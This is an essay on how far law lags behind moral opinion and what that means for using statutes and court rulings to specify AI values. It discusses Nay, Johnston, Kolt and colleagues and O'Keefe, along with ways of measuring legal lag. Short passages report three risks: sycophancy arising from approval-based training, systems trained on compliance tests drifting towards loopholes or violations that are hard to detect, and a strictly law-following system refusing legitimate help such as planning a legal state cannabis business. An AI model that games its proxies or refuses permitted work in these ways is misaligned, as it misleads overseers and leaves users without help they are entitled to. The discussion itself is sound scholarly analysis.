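# Law as a proxy for morality: the delay between legal change and moral opinion, and what it means for specifying AI values

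## Law, moral opinion and the task of giving an AI values

Laws and court decisions form a detailed public record of what people may and may not do. Several researchers have proposed that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on this record when deciding what their systems should aim for and avoid. How well this would work depends partly on how closely the law matches people's moral views and how quickly it changes when those views do.

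The United States Congress has not caught up with public opinion on marijuana. The polling series in Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026) begins in 1969, when 12% of adults wanted marijuana to be legal and 84% wanted it to be illegal. Support for legalization has been above half in every poll since 2013, though it fell from 70% in 2023 to 64% in 2025. Nearly half the states now allow recreational use. Federal law still prohibited marijuana in May 2026, although the Trump administration had relaxed the federal rules on medical use.

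Suppose a developer trained an AI on the federal statutes as a record of what Americans value. The AI would learn that Americans think cannabis use is wrong enough to punish. That would have been a fair summary of opinion in 1969. In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey, however, 55% of respondents wanted the drug legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% wanted it banned outright. Adding state statutes to the training data would help somewhat. The AI would then find that state laws differ from federal law and from one another, and it could perhaps infer from the direction of recent changes which way opinion was moving.

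The polls also need careful reading, because a person can want a ban lifted and still disapprove of the habit. High Times' *Gallup Cannabis Crosstabs 2026* (2026) reports that Americans split 47% to 46% on whether cannabis has a positive or a negative effect on most people who use it. Even that question is about effects, and someone may think using cannabis is unhealthy without thinking it immoral. So there is good evidence that most Americans reject the federal ban, but much weaker evidence about whether they think the conduct it bans is wrong.

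### Positive law, prevailing moral opinion and critical morality

Positive law is the set of rules in force in a jurisdiction, whatever their moral merit. "Positive" comes from "posited", as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains, and distinguishes law that somebody has laid down from law that is supposed to follow from nature or morality. Whether a rule belongs to positive law depends on how it came about, for instance whether a legislature passed it or a court with the necessary authority announced it. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin gave the idea its standard form, quoted in INFLIBNET's *The Philosophy of HLA Hart*: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." Some philosophers of law hold instead that a sufficiently unjust rule is no law at all. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, defended Austin's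 separation of the law that is from the law that ought to be. Readers who disagree with Austin and Hart can still use "positive law" as a name for the rules that officials in fact apply.

Prevailing moral opinion is what most people in a society hold to be right or wrong at a given time. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who wrote that 1958 defence, used a similar term, "positive morality", which he took from the nineteenth-century Utilitarians. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), excerpted in Burra's university course packet *HUL 360* (2018), he defined it as "the morality actually accepted and shared by a given social group". A view held by a bare majority is less than a shared morality, and the difference can matter. For example, 63% of American adults under 30 want cannabis to be legal for both medical and recreational use, against 34% of those aged 75 and over. The national figure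 combines groups that disagree, and it can change because individuals change their minds or because one generation replaces another.

Critical morality, also Hart's term, consists of the moral standards by which one can judge both the law and prevailing opinion to be mistaken. Hart contrasted the moral opinions that members of a group actually hold with those that a person could reasonably defend. Philosophers draw much the same distinction between two senses of the word "morality", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* calls descriptive (the code that some society has) and normative (the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions). No agreed text of critical morality exists, so anyone who calls a law or a popular belief mistaken has to argue for that judgment.

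Hart gave the example of a society whose members condemn association between white and black people as immoral and punish it by law. The law there matches moral opinion exactly, with no delay. Hart's point was that this match does not show that the punishment is justified. A researcher who measured only the gap between the law and surveyed opinion would find no problem.

In the case of adultery, all three standards can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* notes that adultery is still a crime in certain US states. John Kleinig, in a chapter that Burra also reprints, writes that people may well think it a moral failing but generally no longer regard it as a matter for the criminal courts. If a married couple agree that each may have affairs, those affairs are still crimes under a statute with no exception for consent. Many of their neighbours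 would think the couple were doing wrong but would be astonished to see them prosecuted. John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and Kleinig reads him as suggesting, more controversially, that only conduct that harms others is morally wrong. By that standard the couple have done nothing wrong, so long as nobody else suffers by the arrangement. Someone who believes that marriage vows bind whatever the spouses later agree would apply a different critical standard and condemn them. Neither the law nor public opinion can settle that disagreement, because it is about critical morality.

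### Value specification, proxies and Goodhart's law

Value specification is the part of AI alignment that involves stating, in rules, examples or training signals, what a system should aim at and avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) separates the normative problem of specifying how a system should act from the technical problem of making it comply. The delay between law and moral opinion belongs to the normative problem, because a system that complied perfectly could still be following the values of thirty years ago.

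Developers cannot simply write the right values down, as Nay (2023) explains in *Law Informs Code*. A complete specification would assign a value to every action in every state of the world, which is unmanageable beyond a very limited set of cases. Developers therefore train a system on a sample of situations and rely on it to generalise to the rest. The trained system has what Nay calls a "coarse map" of what people prefer, and it will often choose badly where the map is wrong or blank.

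A proxy is something measurable that one uses in place of what one cares about. A developer may care whether an answer was good for the person who received it, but that can't be measured directly, and training requires scores for a very large number of answers. In the usual method, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, people or other AI systems judge a model's outputs against specifications that the developer has typically written, and further training shifts the model towards outputs that do well. They class "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness" among the proxies now in use, and they observe that optimising for these proxies can produce sycophantic systems. People tend to like agreement, so a system scored on their approval can raise its score by agreeing with them.

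Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of this problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a teacher wants her pupils to read more and counts the books they finish. At first the count is a decent guide. One girl reads four novels of 300 pages in a term, 1,200 pages in all, and pupils who read less finish fewer books. Then the teacher offers a prize for the highest count. The same girl switches to picture books of 40 pages and finishes fifteen. Her count has nearly quadrupled, but her reading has halved to 600 pages. The count was reliable only as long as nobody chose books to raise it, and the prize gave every pupil a reason to look for books that would add to the count with little reading.

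Law would also be a proxy if a developer used it to represent what people think is right, and it could fail in two separate ways. First, it can be out of date. The federal cannabis statute would mislead an AI about present opinion even if nobody had ever rewarded the system for anything, so this failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Second, it can fail when developers optimise for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who work to raise scores on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently steer their systems towards loopholes or violations that are hard to detect, though they add that lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients too. Better tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour may reduce this gaming, but they would not make an old statute current. The two faults can compound each other, because an old rule leaves a wider gap between what it permits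 and what people would now accept, and a system optimising hard for legality can exploit that gap.

### Three claims about law and opinion

Discussions of law as a source of values tend to treat three claims as one: that law follows moral opinion, that it follows late, and that an AI should follow moral opinion. Nay's description of public law bears on all three. He writes that it can serve as an "up-to-date knowledge base of democratically endorsed values". "Democratically endorsed" implies that the content of law comes from what citizens think, and "up-to-date" implies that any delay is small. By offering this knowledge base as the target for alignment, Nay also implies that an AI ought to be guided by those values. He concedes that law partly reflects historically contingent political power and aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly, which weakens the first claim. But he prefers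 law to surveys, hired annotators and the beliefs of developers because he thinks each of these lacks an authoritative way of combining what different people want.

"Law follows opinion" is an empirical claim about cause and effect. Showing that a law matches majority opinion at one moment would not establish it, since legislators might have acted first and changed the public's mind, or some outside event might have changed both. The evidence has to show that opinion changed, that the law changed afterwards, and that there is some reason to connect the two. Even within one country, whether law appears to follow opinion can depend on which lawmaker one looks at. On cannabis, the states and Congress suggest opposite answers.

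The claim that law lags behind moral opinion assumes that law follows opinion at all, and testing it requires deciding when opinion counts as having changed. In the cannabis series, adults favoured legalisation by 50% to 46% in 2011, opposed it by 50% to 48% in 2012, and favoured it again by 58% to 39% in 2013. Someone who starts counting at the first lead gets a different delay from someone who waits for a lasting majority, so the delay needs a formal definition before anyone can measure it.

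Whether an AI should follow moral opinion is itself a moral question, so polling and legal history do not bear on it directly. In a similar dispute about legislators in the 1960s, the English judge Patrick Devlin argued that a lawmaker has to find out "not the true belief but the common belief". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted the morality behind the law to belong to the society living under it, and he distrusted any educated elite that claimed moral expertise. The same worry applies to AI, because the people writing the specifications work for a small number of companies. Nay raises it when he asks who gets a say in choosing the "ethics" that developers embed.

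The objection is that common beliefs can be terrible, as in Hart's segregated society. Devlin himself did not always defer to common opinion. He treated liberty and privacy as limits on the criminal law without asking whether ordinary people cared about either, which his critics find inconsistent. Hart's further argument is hard to answer. The claim that a society may enforce its accepted morality is itself a claim of critical morality, so pointing to what some society accepts cannot prove it. Similarly, if a survey found that nine people in ten wanted AI systems to follow majority opinion, the result would be a reason only for someone who already thought that majorities should decide. A defender of following majority opinion has to argue from something else, such as fairness in who decides or distrust of the alternatives, and those arguments may well be good.

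Someone can also want AI systems to respect the law while rejecting the claim about opinion. Kolt and colleagues argue mainly from legitimacy, because law in a democracy ideally comes from public and accountable procedures, unlike companies' specifications. On that view, a gap between the law and public opinion is not in itself a defect, since people who lose a vote, or who have not yet won one, normally remain bound by the result.

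### Obeying the law and inferring values from it

An AI can treat the law as a constraint on how it pursues goals that come from a user's instructions or a developer's specification. If a company asks such a system to market a product, it will write the advertisements but leave out fraudulent claims. Cullen O'Keefe, whom Nay cites, calls a system that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules "law-following AI." Kolt and colleagues likewise describe compliance as a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical conduct but insufficient, because the law does not address many moral questions and encodes only a small part of what a community values.

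An AI can also infer values from the law. It treats statutes and judgments as evidence of what people care about, and applies what it has learned in situations that no statute covers. This is the more ambitious use, and much of Nay's article is about it. He treats law as an expression of what society values rather than as a deterrent.

Delay causes different harm in each case. A system that obeys the law will follow an outdated prohibition and refuse to help with something that most people now accept. For example, it may refuse to help an adult in Colorado plan a small cannabis shop because federal law prohibits the business, although state law allows it. An outdated permission leaves the system free to do something that most people now condemn, unless another part of its specification stops it. These errors are irritating and sometimes serious, but they are limited to the conduct the rule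 covers. They also end when the legislature changes the rule, provided that the system consults current law.

When an AI system infers a moral view from a law and gets it wrong, the error can affect its advice on matters the law doesn't cover. A system might conclude from the federal ban on cannabis that Americans disapprove of intoxication for pleasure. That conclusion could then affect how it words a health leaflet, or whether it thinks a job applicant's past drug use reflects on his character. Repealing the ban would not necessarily correct the error, because decades of old statutes, prosecutions and judgments would remain in the training data, and the system would have to recognise them as superseded.

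Yet a system that infers values can weigh the federal statute against the state reforms and the polls, and conclude that the statute is weak evidence of what Americans now believe. A strictly obedient system may have the same information and conclude that most people reject the rule, but it will still refuse.

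## The case for using law as a source of values for AI

The argument for giving AI systems values drawn from law usually runs as follows:

1. An AI system needs values, and whoever chooses them should have the authority to do so.
2. In a democracy, law is the most legitimate record of what the society values.
3. Law is detailed, and courts have tested it on real disputes.
4. Law updates itself, because legislatures and courts keep revising it.
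5. So an AI system should take its values from law.

The conclusion also depends on no other source doing better overall. A defender can admit that law is slow, vague or unfair in places and still be right to prefer it if the alternatives are worse.

### Nay's argument

John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai and has affiliations with Stanford and Vanderbilt, circulated his version of the argument in 2022 and restated it in 2025. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, he separates the problem of making a system serve its user from the problem of making it acceptable to everyone else. A system that served its user perfectly could harm other people, because some users would ask it to.

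For the individual user, Nay looks to contracts and legal standards. Neither a contract nor a training set covers every situation that will arise, and general legal standards, which are separate from the terms of any contract, can fill the gaps in both. One such standard is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as a trustee to act in another person's interest. For society at large, he looks to public law, such as statutes and regulations, mainly as a guide to what an AI should not do.

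Public law matters because people disagree about morality. Anyone who wants to combine their views into a single standard has to decide whose views to include, how to find out what they are, and how to add them up. Nay takes this list from the researcher Seth Baum. Democracies already have working answers to these questions, and Nay would rather developers borrow them than invent new ones in universities and companies.

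Nay considers two alternatives to law. A developer could train a system on ordinary people's moral judgments, collected from their behaviour or from surveys. Nay objects that behaviour would teach the system how a largely unethical world acts, and that surveys have no authority and go out of date almost at once. A developer could instead build in an ethical theory, to which Nay has six objections. No theory is precise enough to program. None has been rigorously tested outside universities, so a system would have few records of its application to learn from. Ethics has no settled precedents, and reasonable people disagree about which theory is right. Even if developers agreed on one, they would have no way to persuade everyone else to accept it. Society also has no process for revising a theory as its ethics improve. Finally, companies want to avoid liability, so they have a reason to choose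 an AI that keeps to the law, whereas one that put morality first might put them at a disadvantage.

The objection about testing is overstated, because doctors and other professionals have applied written codes of ethics to real cases for generations. The objection about precedent needs some qualification, since judges also disagree, but a final court of appeal can end a lawsuit and nobody has that authority over a philosophical argument. The commercial objection supports less than Nay wants, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to buy a system that obeys the law, but no particular reason to buy one that studies statutes to learn what people care about.

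Nay also concedes that law doesn't contain all of citizens' moral views, and that developers will need ethics as well where it is "silent" or "prejudiced". He acknowledges that interest groups influence legislation, and that political bias affects courts and agencies that are supposed to be independent. He adds that public law mostly forbids things, so it may offer little guidance on what good an AI should try to do. The restatement makes its case for AI in general, but in places it claims a narrower scope for the method, describing the most ambitious goal as building legal concepts into "specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems".

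A sceptic can press these concessions further by arguing that much of the argument's appeal comes from what democratic law is supposed to be, while a developer can train a system only on the statutes and judgments that real legislatures and courts have produced. Some of these are cruel, and they differ between countries and even between states of the same country, as they do on abortion. They are useful evidence about human values, but so are novels, histories and the way people treat one another. A capable AI could learn from all of these sources, and it isn't obvious why the legal texts should count for more.

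Nay defends using law on the grounds that people need a process they will accept when they disagree. He writes that aligning AI with many people through ethics would require something like a "council on AI ethics" whose decisions everyone affected would respect, which he thinks is hopelessly impractical. Legislatures and courts already have that standing in a democracy, whatever their faults.

Nay and the sceptic are partly answering different questions. One is which texts give the best evidence of what people value. Law has no special status here, and last month's survey may be better evidence than an old statute. The other question is whose decision should stand when people want incompatible things. Novels and surveys can't help with this because nobody has agreed to be bound by them. Nay is much more convincing on the second question, but his argument also relies on law as evidence of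 what people value.

### Legislation, polls and "automatic syncing"

Nay argues that legislation is the best source of information about citizens' attitudes and that polls are arguably the second best. He says polls cover only mainstream issues, do not exist at the local level, and their results change with the wording and the sampling. Legislators, he argues, are expert at interpreting polls and risk their jobs if they misjudge the public. He follows the legal scholar Richard McAdams in treating a statute as a summary of the polls that legislators relied on, weighted by how much they trusted each one.

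Some statutes carry more moral information than others. Nay cites the view that the Endangered Species Act symbolises a conception of how people should relate to their environment. A ban on using a phone while driving shows that legislators think doing both at once is dangerous. A rule about which side of the road to drive on shows only that everyone needs to drive on the same side. A system that learned values from law would have to tell these kinds of statute apart.

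Nay is right that polls have weaknesses, but his argument works best for a bill that has just passed. A statute from 1970 at best summarizes what legislators believed about voters in 1970, and few if any current legislators will have voted on it. Nay accepts part of this point. He suggests that recent legislation may be a more up-to-date check on attitudes, and he calls for research on weighting laws by how well they express current views.

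Nay's main claim about delay follows from his complaint that ethical theory has no process for revision. Almost every past generation held some values that people now find abominable, and later generations will probably say the same of ours, so he doesn't want to build today's ethics permanently into AI systems. Law has formal procedures for amendment. Nay says that if a system is capable enough to understand law and uses it as a key source of values, the result is "automatic syncing" with society's latest settled values.

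An AI that follows the law will keep up with people's values only if the law changes when those values change and the AI then picks up the change in the law. Nay's mechanism handles only the second step. Suppose a majority comes to accept some practice in 2030, the legislature repeals the ban on it in 2045, and an AI checks the statute book every night. The AI will never be more than a day behind the law, but by the time of the repeal it will be fifteen years behind the majority. Amendment procedures show that legislators can revise a law, but finding out whether they do so promptly requires evidence.

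Kolt and colleagues also describe law as a target that updates "automatically", but more cautiously. They note that developers will have to keep revising the legal databases that a system consults and the tests that measure its compliance. They also mention the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to react to new technology only after the fact. Nay's claim depends instead on whether law keeps up with moral opinion, and a legal system could keep up with moral opinion but not technology, or the reverse.

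### Consensus ethics or a lower bound

Jeffrey Johnston makes a stronger claim than Nay. In *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), he calls democratically developed law "essentially equivalent to consensus ethics", meaning the values that people in a society come to share through reasoning and negotiation. He disagrees with Nay's decision to treat ethics as secondary and separate from law. In his view, every legal system has a core of moral values, often stated in a preamble or a declaration of rights, surrounded by a much larger shell of detailed rules, and the core should prevail when the two conflict.

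He also defines law very broadly, to include statutes, court decisions, contracts, the rules of homeowners' associations, professional codes and the laws of chess. This makes the link with ethics easier to defend, since a code of medical ethics counts as law. It also means his claim covers much more than positive law.

The meaning of the equivalence depends on what counts as democratic law. Johnston writes that democratic law, to be effective, should reflect enough agreement among a significant majority of the people it affects. If only rules that meet this standard count, the equivalence is nearly true by definition, but a developer would have to check each statute against public opinion before using it, and the federal ban on cannabis would fail that check. If every rule a democracy has enacted counts, the equivalence is a factual claim, and the same ban is a counterexample.

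Johnston himself expects law and public opinion to conflict sometimes, and he proposes three remedies. Officials can reinterpret or amend the detailed rules to fit the core values. They can amend the core if the consensus has shifted. If false information or bad actors have misled people, society can act to reaffirm the old values, leaving the law unchanged and expecting opinion to return to it. Somebody has to judge whether a new majority reflects a real change of values or a mistake, and an AI that had read only the statutes could not make that judgment.

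Johnston regards some delay as an advantage. He argues that legal systems respond to changes in moral values but also guard against overly rapid change, and that this protection will matter more if AI speeds up lawmaking. Both can be true if the delay is long enough to filter out passing moods and short enough to catch lasting changes. Johnston gives no figure for either limit, and he lists slowness to amend among the justified criticisms of existing legal systems. He thinks improving those systems should take priority over further AI development.

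Kolt and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that law is only a lower bound, to which developers would add further aims such as supporting users' long-term health and well-being. They can accept that law and consensus ethics differ, because they expect other methods to supply what law leaves out. Delay can still be a problem for their approach, because extra ethical aims can make up for an outdated permission but can't allow conduct that an outdated ban forbids. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful, and that in extreme cases a well-aligned system would refuse to follow the law.

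### Content, methods and structures

Kolt and colleagues sort proposals by whether they draw on law's content, its methods of reasoning, or its structures for managing relationships. The delay between legal change and moral opinion is mainly a problem for proposals that use law's content.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law, so they would refuse illegal orders. By AI agents, O'Keefe and colleagues mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The proposal is aimed above all at high-stakes settings such as government, where officials might one day replace human staff with software. Human employees sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but agents without this design, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", might be much more willing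 to carry them out. Suing someone afterwards may not help much, because legal immunities often protect the state and its employees.

The proposal would require new law, since legal duties currently fall on people and on organisations that act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislators to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that satisfy them. They point out that current systems can read statutes in ordinary language, whereas earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few rules into code in advance. Current systems can also search for recent changes, which should keep an agent close to the law as it stands. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for compliance with a broad set of requirements, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Moral opinion probably changes slowly on much of this, since people are unlikely to stop supporting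 bans on murder or extortion.

Nicholas Caputo's 2025 work is about legal methods, and Kolt and colleagues cite it for the idea that an AI could use legal techniques of interpretation when its instructions don't settle what to do. In one of their illustrations, a user asks a system to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts, and the system's only guidance is to "respect privacy". It could compare the request with similar past cases and consider the purpose of the instruction, as a judge might. The text it interprets could be a specification the company wrote last week, so the system wouldn't have to rely on an outdated statute. But legal methods can also introduce delays. Reasoning from precedent ties new decisions to old ones, and under originalism, a theory used mainly for constitutions, a text is read as people understood it when it was adopted.

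Kolt and colleagues cite Jack Boeglin's 2026 work for the idea that legal structures for trust and cooperation could make AI systems more reliable and predictable. Their main example is agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. It limits what an agent may do without permission and sometimes requires the agent to go back and ask what was meant. An AI assistant that handled someone's money could work under similar limits. These rules are old, but their usefulness here doesn't depend on whether they match current moral opinion.

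Caputo, Boeglin and O'Keefe co-wrote the survey with Kolt and other colleagues, so the classification partly reflects how they see their own work. Nay fits all three groups because he uses public law for its content, legal interpretation for its methods, and contracts and fiduciary duty for their structures. Only his use of public law depends on the law keeping up with moral opinion.

### Whose law, and who made it

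The claim that law is the most legitimate source of values depends on how the law was made. Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies governed by the rule of law. Nay says in a footnote that his approach is "premised on law from democracy", and adds that democracy is increasingly common around the world. Even if he is right, that doesn't help someone who lives under a dictatorship now. A dictatorship's law against insulting the president is good evidence of what the president wants, but an AI that treated it as a record of public values would be wrong from the day the law passed, before public opinion had time to change.

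A developer could give users in such a country the values found in the laws of democracies elsewhere. Those values might well be better, but the users never voted on them, so the argument from authority would no longer apply. International human rights law, which Kolt and colleagues suggest as one response to unjust domestic law, has a stronger claim to belong to everyone, but governments negotiate the treaties, and some of those governments are not democratic.

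In democracies, too, many people have no say in the law. Children can't vote, and foreign residents usually can't vote in national elections. An AI system whose values come from American law may also affect people in other countries, who had no part in making that law. A developer who turns to law therefore still faces Baum's question of whose views to include. The developer has adopted the electorate's answer, which may be reasonable but leaves people out. Johnston's test, which requires agreement among those affected, is more demanding, and many laws would probably not meet it.

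Old laws make this worse. Most American women could not vote in federal elections in 1910, so a federal statute from that year that is still in force was passed by a Congress they had no part in electing. Later voters left it in place, but that may not show consent, because they may never have thought about it. Nay recognises that historical injustices can keep some areas of law from changing fast enough to express current views.

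AI could also weaken the link between law and the people who live under it. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems may help write legislation and judicial opinions, and would then in effect be writing their own rules. For a similar reason, Nay wants only humans to make law. If an AI drafts a statute and legislators pass it without much thought, the statute is poor evidence of what anybody values.

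Even if every law came from a perfect democracy, a developer would have to decide which country's law to use. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the country where the system operates, the country where its servers are, and the home country of its developer, its user or anyone its actions affect. They also ask who should decide, with candidates including legislators, courts, developers and users. Suppose a user in Germany asks an American company's system to help write an article denying the Holocaust. Publishing it can be a crime in Germany, while the US Constitution generally protects such speech.

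When laws differ between jurisdictions, a system that only has to obey the law faces a familiar legal problem. Lawyers have an established body of rules, called conflict of laws, for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Courts reach answers, though these can be complicated. A system that infers values from law has no equivalent rules. For example, conflict of laws doesn't determine whether the system should adopt German or American attitudes to free speech when advising a student about a school debate.

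If the developer settles the question, companies regain some of the power that using law was supposed to take from them. The same applies to other choices that Kolt and colleagues describe, such as which areas of law to include and which theory of interpretation to use. A company that picked American law, left out international law and read every statute literally would shape the system's values considerably without writing any of them. Legislators could make these choices instead, but they would first have to pass laws on the subject. Nay develops his proposal for American law and leaves other countries for later work. He suggests looking for features that legal systems share across cultures, which would reduce conflicts but discard much of the detail that made law attractive.

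### Which premises delay can damage

Evidence of a delay between legal change and moral opinion does not affect the premise that an AI needs values chosen by someone with the authority to choose them. A long delay would not give AI companies any more authority to choose those values.

How the delay affects the legitimacy premise depends on where law's legitimacy comes from. Kolt and colleagues mention public support for the procedures that make law and public acceptance of its content. A properly enacted statute keeps its procedural legitimacy until it is repealed, but loses the second kind as public opinion moves away from it. Nay's argument needs both, because he calls law the most democratic expression of "the norms and values of the governed". A statute that still binds the governed doesn't express what they think if they stopped holding its values twenty years ago.

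The premise that law is detailed and well tested mostly holds even when law lags behind moral opinion. Litigation shows how a rule applies to awkward facts, and that knowledge remains valid when opinion changes. But courts applying a statute don't usually ask whether the public still agrees with it. A rule in force for a century may also have far more case law than its replacement, so the most detailed records may concern rules that people have since rejected.

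The delay between moral opinion and legal change most weakens the premise that law updates itself. The premise could hold if the typical delay were two years, but not if it were thirty, at least for a system meant to express present values. Downloading each new statute sooner would not change this.

None of this would settle the conclusion by itself, because the conclusion compares law with other sources of values. A company's specification can be up to date but accountable to nobody, and a poll can be recent but fail to cover the case at hand. Johnston's equivalence between law and consensus ethics is the most vulnerable, since even a moderate delay means that the two regularly differ. Nay's position depends on how long the delay is and which subjects it affects. For Kolt and colleagues, the main problem would be old prohibitions. The delay would matter little for O'Keefe and colleagues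 as long as they kept to the core of the criminal law.

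## How the delay between law and opinion is defined and measured

Legal lag is the time from a stated change in prevailing moral opinion to the matching change in law. To measure it, a researcher picks a threshold, such as the support of more than half of adults, and finds two dates. If opinion crosses the threshold in year t_M and the law changes in year t_L, then:

legal lag = t_L − t_M

Suppose most people in a country come to accept divorce in 1960 and its parliament permits divorce in 1972. The legal lag is 12 years. If parliament had acted in 1955, the lag would be −5 years, or a legal lead of five years. Researchers have to choose how to date both events, and their choices can change the result by a decade or reverse its sign.

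### Dating the two changes

Either 2011 or 2013 is a defensible date for the change in opinion in the American cannabis polls. The choice affects the measured lag of the federal ban. It also determines whether Colorado's law changed before or after opinion, because voters there legalised recreational use in 2012.

| Change in opinion | t_M | Federal ban, by May 2026 | Colorado's reform of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
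| First national lead for legalisation | 2011 | lag of at least 15 years | lag of 1 year |
| Start of the lasting national majority | 2013 | lag of at least 13 years | lead of 1 year |
| Majority among adults aged 75 and over | not reached by 2026 | no lag yet | lead of at least 14 years |

The measured delay between law and opinion depends on whose opinion is counted. For a state law, opinion in that state is a better comparison than opinion in the whole country. Colorado's reform passed by popular vote, so most of the Coloradans who voted on it supported it, whatever the rest of the country thought.

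A higher threshold gives a later t_M and therefore a shorter lag. Suppose support for a reform starts at 40% and rises by two points a year, and the legislature acts after 12 years. Support reaches 50% in year 5, 60% in year 10 and 66% in year 13. The lag is therefore seven years with a 50% threshold and two years with a 60% threshold, but with a 66% threshold it is minus one year, because the law changed first. Half is the usual rule for deciding elections, while a larger majority comes closer to what Hart meant by a morality that a group shares. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can produce almost any lag, so it is better to fix it beforehand or to report results for several thresholds.

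The wording of the question can have the same effect. Support for legal cannabis has passed a 60% threshold in the long-running poll series, which asks only whether the drug should be legal, but support for legal recreational use has not passed it in the January 2026 survey, which also let people choose legalization for medical use only.

The date of the legal change is usually easier to find, but it isn't always obvious which date to use. A legislature may pass a reform in one year and bring it into force in another. Reform may also happen in stages, as it has begun to with medical cannabis at the federal level. The text of an old adultery statute may be fifty years behind opinion even though police and prosecutors stopped enforcing it long ago. An AI that learns from statutes would encounter the text, so the date of repeal matters most for that purpose.

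### Reforms that have not happened yet

The federal cannabis ban has no t_L, the date of legal change, so only a minimum lag is known. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out censored cases makes the law appear to follow opinion faster than it does, because the slowest reforms are most likely to be missing.

Suppose that majorities in five countries turned against some punishment in 1990. Three of the countries abolished it after 4, 8 and 12 years, and the other two still had it in 2026. The average lag among the completed reforms is 8 years. Counting the unfinished cases at the 36 years they have already lasted raises the average to at least 19.2 years. The median is 12 years whatever happens next, because both missing values must be larger than that. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods for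 estimating survival times would work here too.

Some unfinished cases may never be completed. If support for legal marijuana kept slipping and fell below half before Congress acted, the majority that the law had yet to follow would be gone. One could record this as the law failing to respond or, as Johnston might prefer, as a delay that protected the country from a short-lived shift in opinion. The start of a lag can also be uncertain. If the first poll on a subject already shows a majority, opinion crossed the threshold at some unknown earlier time, and the measured lag is again only a minimum.

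### Congruence and responsiveness

For many laws there is no poll series long enough to date the change in opinion. Political scientists have mostly measured congruence and responsiveness instead.

Congruence is agreement between a law and the majority view at one moment. Matsusaka (2024) gives a general formula for legislators, congruence = f(Y_n − Y_n*), where Y_n is what legislator n does, such as a vote, and Y_n* is what the legislator's constituents would prefer. The function f is highest when the two are equal and falls as the difference between them grows. For a legislator who is 4 points away from the constituents, f(x) = −|x| gives a score of −4, while f(x) = −x² gives −16 because it gives more weight to large differences. The formula also works for laws, if Y is the law and Y* is what the majority wants. When a policy can only be in force or not in force, researchers report the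 percentage of cases in which it matches what the majority wants.

Responsiveness is the degree to which a change in opinion is followed by a change in law. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression:

Y_n = α + β·Y_n* + e_n

Here β is the average difference in action that goes with a one-unit difference in what citizens want, α is a constant, and e_n is what the equation leaves unexplained. If legislators ignored citizens, β would be zero, so Matsusaka (2025) treats a positive β as a sign of some representation. He notes that researchers can estimate β across places at one time or across time. Only the estimate across time directly tests whether law changes after opinion does.

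The same laws can score high on responsiveness and low on congruence, or the reverse. Suppose people in three states want minimum sentences for burglary of two, four and six years, and the statutes set five, seven and nine. Responsiveness is perfect, since β is 1, yet every statute is three years harsher than the public wants. In three other states, people want 3.9, 4 and 4.1 years, and the statutes all set four. There β is zero, although every statute is within 0.1 years of what the public wants.

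Congruence doesn't measure the length of the delay either. If the majority on each issue reversed every 40 years and the law followed ten years later, law and opinion would disagree for ten years in every 40. A survey of many such issues at one moment would show 75% congruence. It would show the same figure if opinion reversed every 20 years and the law followed after five, or if three-quarters of laws always matched opinion and the rest never did, however long people waited.

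### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, introduced the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds, and that people suffer from the mismatch until the slower part adjusts. Typically, technology and other material conditions change first, and customs, institutions and beliefs follow. In one of his examples, factory machines maimed American workers for decades before states began widely adopting workers' compensation laws in about 1910.

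Ogburn's idea is broader than legal lag because it starts from a change in conditions, so moral opinion can lag too. People might still think that an injured worker has only himself to blame long after machines have made that untrue in most cases. A statute that reflected their view would have no legal lag, but in Ogburn's terms both the statute and the opinion would lag behind conditions.

The pacing problem is narrower, since it concerns only how far law falls behind technology. Suppose a new kind of surveillance camera goes on sale in 2010, most people come to think one use of it is wrong in 2018, and the legislature bans that use in 2021. The law is 11 years behind the technology but only three years behind moral opinion. Complaints that law can't keep up with technology are therefore weak evidence that law lags behind moral opinion.

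### A simple model of delay

Suppose one can place the law and public opinion on the same scale, from 0 for complete prohibition to 100 for complete freedom. Let L be the position of the law and M the position that the average citizen prefers. A simple model of how law follows opinion is:

dL/dt = k(M − L)

The equation sets the speed at which the law changes equal to the gap between opinion and law multiplied by k, the share of the gap that the law closes per year. If opinion is at 60, the law is at 40 and k is 0.1, the law moves by 2 points a year.

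If opinion instead rises steadily by 2 points a year, starting level with the law, the law barely moves at first because the gap is small. It speeds up as the gap widens. At a gap of 20 points, the law would move by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points a year, as fast as opinion, and the gap would stop growing. The gap approaches this limit over time, reaching 12.6 points after ten years, 17.3 after twenty and 19 after thirty. Opinion takes ten years to rise by 20 points, so the law's delay approaches ten years.

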